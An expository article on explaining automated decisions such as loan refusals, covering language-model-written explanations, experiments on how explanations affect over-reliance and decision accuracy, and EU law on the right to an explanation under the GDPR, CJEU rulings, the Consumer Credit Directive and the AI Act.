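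The test covered 20 language models and seven rule systems, three for benefits and four for access to computer systems. On refusals with several possible reasons, the leading commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. When language models acting as judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they did not detect the problem and rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge almost always rated valid explanations above invalid ones.

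An explanation can be recourse-valid and still contain bad advice, because the definition requires only that some change to the cited facts would lead to approval. When 13 of the models, mostly small ones, addressed the person directly, their proposed changes led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

Asking for every rule that justified the refusal helped the weaker models considerably. Supplying the complete list of reasons worked better, and three of the weaker models then gave recourse-valid explanations 95% of the time on average. Arunkumar V concludes that organisations should build explanations from the decision rule itself and, when they refuse benefits, give every reason or at least tell the applicant that there are others.

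A lender can do much the same with a learned model. It can compute the reasons from the model that made the decision, have a language model put them into words, apply Pratama and Tseng's checks, and rerun the credit model with any change the letter suggests. The letter will still have the limits of the attributions it is based on, such as their dependence on a baseline.

If a language model made the decision to refuse a loan, the lender has no computed list of reasons to check the refusal letter against. The lender can vary religion or gender across many applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, to see whether the decisions change. It can also correct the problem the letter cites in this applicant's file and see whether the model still refuses the loan. Neither test can show that the letter gives every reason, so the lender should not present the model's explanation as complete.

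## How explanations affect the people who read them

A lender can compute its reasons correctly and word them clearly, and the letter may still leave its reader no better off. Researchers test this with experiments, but when they report that an explanation "worked", they can mean any of four things:

- *Feeling informed*: people say that they understand the system, trust it or find the explanation useful.
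- *Predicting the model*: people can say what the model's output will be in a new case.
- *Catching errors*: people reject the model's advice when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is *over-reliance*.
- *Deciding better*: people's final decisions are right more often, counting both the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

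### Feeling informed

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues published an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a photocopier. A researcher asked to go ahead of each of them. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. When the researcher had twenty pages, 24% agreed if given no reason, 42% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 24% agreed if given the uninformative reason. People seem to have thought about the reason only when the favour was large.

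In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues had thirty people use a prototype app that recommended meals. One group saw real explanations, one saw empty explanations and one saw none. People who read the empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who read the real ones, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

People who are satisfied with an AI system's explanations can perform worse when using it. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports an experiment in which 136 people worked with an AI system that answered questions about short texts and was right only half the time. Performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation, but participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations generally did worse. Distrust was useful because half the answers were wrong, so the link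 would probably be weaker for a more accurate system.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which users wrongly believe they understand a model's logic. Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in 2021 by showing SHAP explanations to people without technical training in two studies, with 40 and 107 participants. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers had tested it. A lender that only asks customers whether they understood a refusal letter could therefore overestimate their understanding.

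### Predicting the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in the main groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The groups differed only in how the model was presented, with either two inputs or eight and with its weights either visible or hidden.

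Participants in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of a two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed them no more closely than people with an eight-input black box followed theirs. They should have followed them more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

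The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights, including this one, corrected the mistake less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights ended up further from the actual price. People who had no model did better on this apartment than those who had one.

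Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. Two later experiments support this. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between clear and black-box models almost disappeared. When people priced every apartment before they saw the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A clear model may still help an auditor who has time to study it, but a user with many cases to get through may benefit more from a warning about unusual ones than from seeing the weights.

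Technical training does not stop people from misreading explanations or trusting them too much. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and charts of an additive model, and surveyed 197 data scientists. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

### Clinicians with a biased model

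A good way to test whether explanations help people notice a model's faults is to introduce a fault deliberately. Jabbour and colleagues did this in a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In six cases they also saw a model's assessment, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had biased.

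According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw an explanation and 231 did not. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the explanation as a heatmap. Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the models changed their accuracy.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
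| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians lost eleven points with the biased model, and the heatmaps recovered about two of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *JAMA research*, in Healthcare IT News, reports that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize" biased models. To see a fault in a heatmap, a kind of saliency map, a clinician has to know what the model should have used and suspect that it used something else.

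### Making errors easier to catch

One remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

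| Condition | Right ingredient, all cases | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Measures to make people think first | 57% | 27% |

In cases the AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time. With the AI's advice and explanation, they hardly ever did. Making them think first recovered part of the loss but did not improve results over all cases. It helped people who enjoy mental effort more than others. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers, including the best substitute, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

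Every group that received AI advice also received explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate the explanations' effect. It does show that people could have rejected much of the bad advice they accepted.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip checking an AI's suggestion when checking is about as hard as doing the task themselves. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI system suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was normally right 80% of the time. The explanation was a path to that exit, drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

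In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Writing the same path as "left, up, right" did not help, because it was too much work to follow. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance. In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version.

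These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can see that an answer is wrong if its path goes through a wall. A loan officer who reads that debt took six points off an applicant's score cannot tell from that explanation whether the applicant would repay. If the explanation includes the debt figure used, however, the officer can at least easily check it against a bank statement.

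*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who made more use of an AI system's explanations reported relying on the system more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. These are correlations, and the one for explanations was small. People who already trusted the system may have been more willing to use its explanations.

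### Deciding better

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI alone had done better in these experiments than people did, with or without its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the AI was right 87.0% of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand it.

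Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer reasoning questions from a law school entrance exam. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

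The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so they often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% in the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to rely on it less.

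In a test using beer reviews, some people saw a human expert's explanations, which included counterarguments whenever the AI was unsure. Of these people, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The group that saw explanations did not make significantly better decisions than the other group.

Results from medicine are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

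*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, and most of them received one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who read the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who received the plain diagnosis.

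Part of this gain may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The gain remained after adjusting for this difference, but there was no significant effect in cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. The form of the explanation mattered too. When the first diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists given the list of five followed that diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with about 30% in the other two groups. The list was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives, but it may have made its first item more convincing.

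### What the reviews combine

Summaries of this research can be confusing because they combine different outcomes. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, analyse 107 experimental papers and trace how explanations influence perceptions such as trust, then behaviour such as reliance, and finally performance. Their review is qualitative, so it gives no average effect. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, sort the measures used in 100 articles into six groups. This helps readers compare studies, but it does not show whether explanations will improve, for example, a hospital's diagnoses.

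The medical imaging review includes studies of satisfaction as well as accuracy, and rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 people who were not medical experts compared three kinds of explanation, and counterfactual images scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is evidence about which explanation people prefer, whereas the neurosurgeons' scores indicate whether explanations improve diagnosis.

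The choice of test cases can also determine a study's result. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept all advice, right or wrong, would have looked successful.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, looked at people's decisions rather than their impressions. Pafla and colleagues cite one that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. In those nine, adding explanations to AI advice had no significant effect on people's accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports that the other covered 370 results on AI-assisted decisions and also found no significant improvement from explanations. Explanations could still help in some tasks and harm in others, as the mazes and the beer reviews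 suggest, with an average effect close to zero.

### The most an explanation could add

When an experiment finds no benefit, people may have ignored a useful explanation, or the explanation may have had nothing to offer. Guo and colleagues propose a way to tell which. Their method starts by defining the decision: the actions available, the fact that the decision-maker does not know, and a score for each combination of the two. It then asks how well an ideal decision-maker would do, who knows exactly how the available information relates to the unknown fact and always picks the action with the best expected score. In symbols,

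R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

Here V is the information available, a is the action, s is the unknown fact and u is the score. The inner E is the expected score of an action given the information, and the outer E averages over all cases. Guo and colleagues use this to define three values:

- The *theoretic value* is R(X) − R(∅), where X is everything in the file and ∅ means no information about the individual case.
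- The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A), where A is the decision that people make without the explanation. It measures what their decisions do not already reflect.
- The *behavioural value* is the difference in people's actual average score with and without the explanation.

Suppose a loan officer scores one point for each correct decision and 70% of applicants would repay. Approving everyone scores an average of 0.70. An ideal reader of the files would score 0.85, so the theoretic value is 0.15. If officers score 0.80 without explanations, and no rule based only on their decisions would score higher, the human-complementary value is 0.05. If they score 0.81 with explanations, the behavioural value is 0.01, a fifth of the possible improvement. If the ideal reader could score only 0.81, the same 0.01 gain would be the most any explanation could achieve.

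Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker, because it is computed from the inputs and the model's output, which that decision-maker already has and uses perfectly. Explanations can help real people only because people overlook or misuse some of that information. The theoretic value therefore depends on the task, not the explanation method, so a deployer can estimate it before choosing a method.

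Applied to Bansal and colleagues' data on beer and book reviews, the method shows that most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions did not already reflect, so their measured effects of between −2 and +1 percentage points are unsurprising. Explanations had much more room to help with the fake hotel reviews, because people could hardly spot the fakes alone. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting *random* words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. As with the empty reason at the photocopier, much of LIME's apparent benefit may not have depended on which words it picked.

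A study that measures an explanation's value by its effect on people's behaviour needs a control group that receives a meaningless explanation. Otherwise, researchers could mistake greater agreement with an accurate AI for better understanding.

Guo and colleagues disagree with Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's advice. For example, a general notice that a model is unreliable for self-employed applicants would not let a loan officer verify any particular score, but it could help her decide when to give more weight to her own knowledge.

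The method scores decisions against a correct answer, which lenders don't have for the people they refuse. It must also account for information outside the file, such as an applicant's new job, because an officer who knows about the job may do better than an ideal reader of the file alone. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether people's unaided decisions contain information missing from the recorded inputs, and raising the benchmark if they do.

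### People affected by a decision

Most participants in these experiments played the role of a user deciding whether to follow the model. A refused applicant does not make that choice, so the results may not carry over. For the applicant, the equivalent of over-reliance would be accepting a wrong refusal because the explanation sounded convincing.

Some experiments ask people to take the applicant's side. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) showed people decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, explained in different styles, and asked how just the decisions seemed. The style mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles and could compare them. A real applicant who gets one letter cannot make that comparison. Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues (2022) varied how much information people received about an automated loan decision. The amount affected whether people felt adequately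 informed, and those who did tended to find the system more trustworthy. In their comments, participants asked for advice they could act on and for the direction in which each factor affects the outcome, neither of which a single SHAP value reliably provides.

Both studies measured perceptions, the outcome that an empty explanation can most easily improve. Neither followed people who had been refused a real loan to see whether they found an error in their file, successfully challenged the decision or were approved later. Real applicants have more at stake than paid volunteers, so they might read a letter more carefully, just as people in the photocopier study paid more attention to the reason when the favour was large. But applicants usually have only one case to learn from and get no feedback on whether they understood the letter.

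Guo and colleagues' approach could be extended to applicants who have been refused. The applicant would decide whether to appeal without knowing whether the refusal was wrong. Unlike the ideal decision-maker, an applicant usually has neither the recorded inputs nor the exact score, so an explanation that discloses them provides new information. An experiment could give people refusals, some with planted errors, vary the explanation in the letter, and count how many wrong and how many correct refusals they appeal. This would test whether explanations help people contest decisions, which a survey of trust or satisfaction cannot do.

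## The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, an applicant refused by a lender has legal grounds to ask which figures the lender used. Three EU laws oblige organisations to explain some automated decisions: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people; the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023; and the AI Act of 2024.

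| Provision | Who may ask | What triggers the duty | What the organisation must deliver | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Nobody needs to ask | Obtaining personal data for fully automated decisions with serious effects | Notice of such decisions, their logic and their likely consequences | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person the data describe | A request about such a decision | The same information, plus a copy of the data | May 2018 |
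| GDPR, Article 22 | The affected person | Such a decision, if it rests on a contract or consent | A human who can intervene, and a chance to object | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A consumer who applies for credit | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, and a review on request | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | A decision with serious effects based on a listed high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect before December 2027 |

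### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A bank that scores its own applicants is a controller, and so is a credit bureau that scores them for other companies.

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit bureaus usually do. Under both, a controller that uses the data for automated decisions must disclose this and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person. Article 15 lets people request the same information later, along with a copy of their own data. The controller normally has a month to reply.

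According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person involve a human, state their view and contest the decision.

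None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards that people should have. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs in which lawmakers give their reasons for a law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

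Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016, before the GDPR applied, with a paper arguing that it would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision, much like the distinction between global and local explanations, and argued that the GDPR required only the general kind. They had three main arguments:

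- The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation into the article on automated decisions. The final text has it only in the recital, so lawmakers had apparently chosen not to make it binding.
- Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains the data, which is usually before it has decided anything. At that stage it can only describe the system.
- Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so it presumably requires the same general description, even if the person asks after the decision.

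They also pointed out that a company could escape Article 22 by giving a human a minor part in the decision, because the decision would then no longer be solely automated.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that the argument gave too little weight to the word "meaningful". In their view, information is meaningful if it helps the recipient do something, such as contest a decision under Article 22. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated, because someone who has a full description of a model and knows their own data can work out why they got their result.

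The imaginary lender's applicant could do this with the formula and three figures. Nobody could do it by hand with a model of thousands of decision trees, so a general description of that model would leave the applicant without a usable account of the refusal. Whether a general description is enough depends on the purpose of Article 15. It is enough if the article exists only to tell people what kind of system is used to judge them, but if the article exists to help them challenge a result, they need to know something about that result.

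### When a score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on the meaning of EU law, first considered a different argument for avoiding Article 22. According to *SCHUFA case*, by the law firm TLT, a German bank had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, based on a score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information, while its business customers made the decisions.

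Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ sued, and the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score by automated means and another company "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had reported that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU cited a gap in protection as a reason for reading "decision" broadly. If only the bank had made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, the bank would have owed applicants an explanation but generally did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to tell them.

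The judgment also made Article 22 stricter. The article is worded as a right, but as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU read it as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A bureau whose customers rely heavily on its scores therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

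The court did not say how strongly a company must rely on a credit score for the score itself to count as an automated decision. A lender that refuses everyone below a cutoff clearly relies on it enough, but one that treats the score as one of ten inputs to its own model may not. The credit bureau has an incentive to describe its customers in the second way, because the lender's own model may then be making the automated decision, and the lender would owe the explanation.

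### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what an explanation must contain. The Austrian case began when a mobile phone company refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more.

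In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The bureau had told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the bureau supplied nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the bureau had already met its duty. CK then sued the city.

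There was a further problem with the bureau's account. The information it had given CK, including a score, presented her as having very good credit, yet the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be trusted with €10 a month. The Vienna court suspected that the bureau's account was untrue. Its expert said that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data the bureau had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
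- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The CJEU did not adopt this list or accept the bureau's "equal weighting". It held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that the information is mainly meant to let people use their Article 22 rights to state their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU used Recital 71 to support this reading of Article 15, so the right no longer depends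 on the recital alone.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and easy to access, and it must show the person which of their data the controller used. The CJEU therefore held that a controller cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the calculation in detail. The controller must still give an explanation when the model is complex.

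This part of the ruling concerns formulas too complex to understand. The imaginary lender's rule fits on one line, and a letter applying it to the applicant's figures would probably be one of the best explanations available.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU left the choice to the Vienna court. Its suggestion doesn't fit well with the purpose it had just described, because counterfactuals serve recourse better than contestation, as Selbst and Barocas pointed out.

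The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the real assessment differed from the one the bureau had shown CK, she could obtain the real one and an explanation of how the bureau had reached it. The CJEU offered less help with checking whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had warned that a right to information is useless if a company can give false information without being caught. The CJEU replied that people can check the accuracy of their own data through the general right of access in Article 15. That right would help CK find a wrong date of birth, but it would not show her whether the bureau had described its method falsely.

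### How the law weighs trade secrets

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in its field, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Under the GDPR, a person's access to their data should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but the organisation holding the data should not withhold all information for that reason.

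The CJEU requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, to give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or court responsible for the case. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed in each case, so a country cannot fix the outcome in advance.

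The explanation need not contain the full formula, so there is often less confidential information at stake than companies suggest. A letter giving the recorded figures and a counterfactual, for example, does not disclose the model's weights. A determined competitor could reconstruct part of the model from many such letters, but that risk justifies limiting some details, not withholding the explanation.

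The procedure also resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to tailor disclosure to its audience, since an authority, whose staff are bound by professional secrecy, can inspect a formula that an applicant never sees. Inspection is also the most plausible way to catch a company whose explanation does not match its model, provided the authority has someone who can spot the mismatch. But inspection starts only after the affected person has complained or sued. CK won a final ruling in 2019, and more than five years later she was still in court over what the bureau had to tell her.

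### What Austrian and German courts did next

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services that it expected a high standard from then on. General descriptions of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and an explanation had to address the individual case. The authority said it would apply the judgment immediately and warned that companies breaching their duty could be fined.

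Austria's Federal Administrative Court then rejected another credit agency's claim that it made no automated decisions, a common defence. The court held that the agency did make them if other companies relied substantially on its scores, according to *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land. In September 2025 the data protection authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had broken Article 22 with an automated score that led to a consumer being denied an energy contract.

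On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court narrowed the right to an explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). In 2021 a man had asked a credit bureau to explain the logic of its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, and a poor score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. The Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was enough to require an explanation. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling. It held that the right requires a concrete automated decision that had legal effects on the person or affected them to a similar degree, and that the possibility of a score influencing somebody is not enough.

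The lower court had not established whether any company had refused the man anything, so the ruling does not mean that he could never get an explanation. It does make the right harder to use. A shop that hides the option to pay by invoice need not tell customers that a score was the reason, and a customer who doesn't know this may be unable to identify the decision that would entitle them to an explanation. But the opposite rule would require bureaus to explain millions of scores that had never harmed anyone.

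On the same day, the court ruled on another man's request for the statistics behind his score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the court considered the score personal data, but not the general economic statistics a bureau uses to calculate it. People therefore cannot demand those statistics as data about themselves. The court expressly left open whether a bureau might have to disclose them when it explains the logic of a decision.

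German courts have also disagreed about how much applicants can demand. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) held that a bureau must explain which inputs affected a score, in what way and with what weight, and that trade secrets did not excuse it from doing so. This goes beyond the counterfactual explanation suggested by the CJEU, which need not reveal any weights. In July the appeal court in Munich (OLG München) took a stricter view of who can sue. Its *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) rejected a claim to stop automated scoring because the claimant had not shown that any decision rested substantially on the score.

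In November 2025, the Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case ordered the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain an individual consumer's score. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a lender had rejected the consumer's loan application after SCHUFA gave them a score of 85.96%, and SCHUFA had not explained which factors produced the score or how much each one counted. In its 2026 ruling on SCHUFA's older score, mentioned earlier, the Federal Court of Justice also sided with consumers whose contracts the score endangers. The right is therefore stronger for someone who can show that a score caused a refusal than for someone who only suspects that a score is working against them.

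### Consumer credit since November 2026

For loans, Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive removes part of this difficulty. It applies whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. Governments have to write the directive into national law, and those rules have applied since 20 November 2026.

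Under these rules, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell them that, along with their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The GDPR does not guarantee as clearly that applicants will know there was automated processing to ask about.

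The lender must give this explanation even if the score came from a bureau whose method it does not know. The information gap from the SCHUFA case could therefore reappear, because the lender might be able to explain only that the score was too low. To get a full explanation, an applicant may have to ask both the lender, under the directive, and the bureau, under the GDPR.

The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It would probably not have helped CK, because a phone service that a customer pays for monthly is not usually credit. It also does not help someone who has been refused a job or a benefit.

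### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation was a late addition to the AI Act, which mostly regulates AI systems as products. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, traces the right to amendments by the European Parliament in June 2023. Neither the European Commission's draft nor the member states' position had contained it. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as, strictly speaking, the only right the Act gives to affected people.

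Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Four conditions apply:

- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system.
- The system appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and is not a safety component of critical infrastructure.
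- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems for hiring, university admission, credit scoring, public benefits, life and health insurance, and the triage of emergency patients, but not software that detects financial fraud. Many diagnostic systems are high-risk because they are medical devices rather than because Annex III lists them, so a patient whose scan a system has flagged may have no right under Article 86.

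Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes part, many of which fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A recital limits this right to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the SCHUFA judgment had already removed much of the need for a separate right, but that lawmakers cannot have meant to enact a provision that adds nothing. They conclude that Article 86 should cover any use of a system capable of significantly influencing the result. On this reading, an employer that uses AI to rank applicants and then interviews the top ten would have to give the applicant ranked eleventh an explanation.

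The right has two further limits. It applies only where no other EU law provides it, so a refused borrower will usually have to start with the GDPR or the consumer credit rules. A provider can also sometimes show that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 does not apply in that case, but they think a deployer should not be able to avoid the duty by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for minor tasks, since it could then do so whenever it liked.

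### Whether lawmakers postponed Article 86

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before then, lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

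Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the amendment postponed the provision that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. Arguably, the right already has effect, because Annex III itself is in force and anyone can check whether it lists credit scoring.

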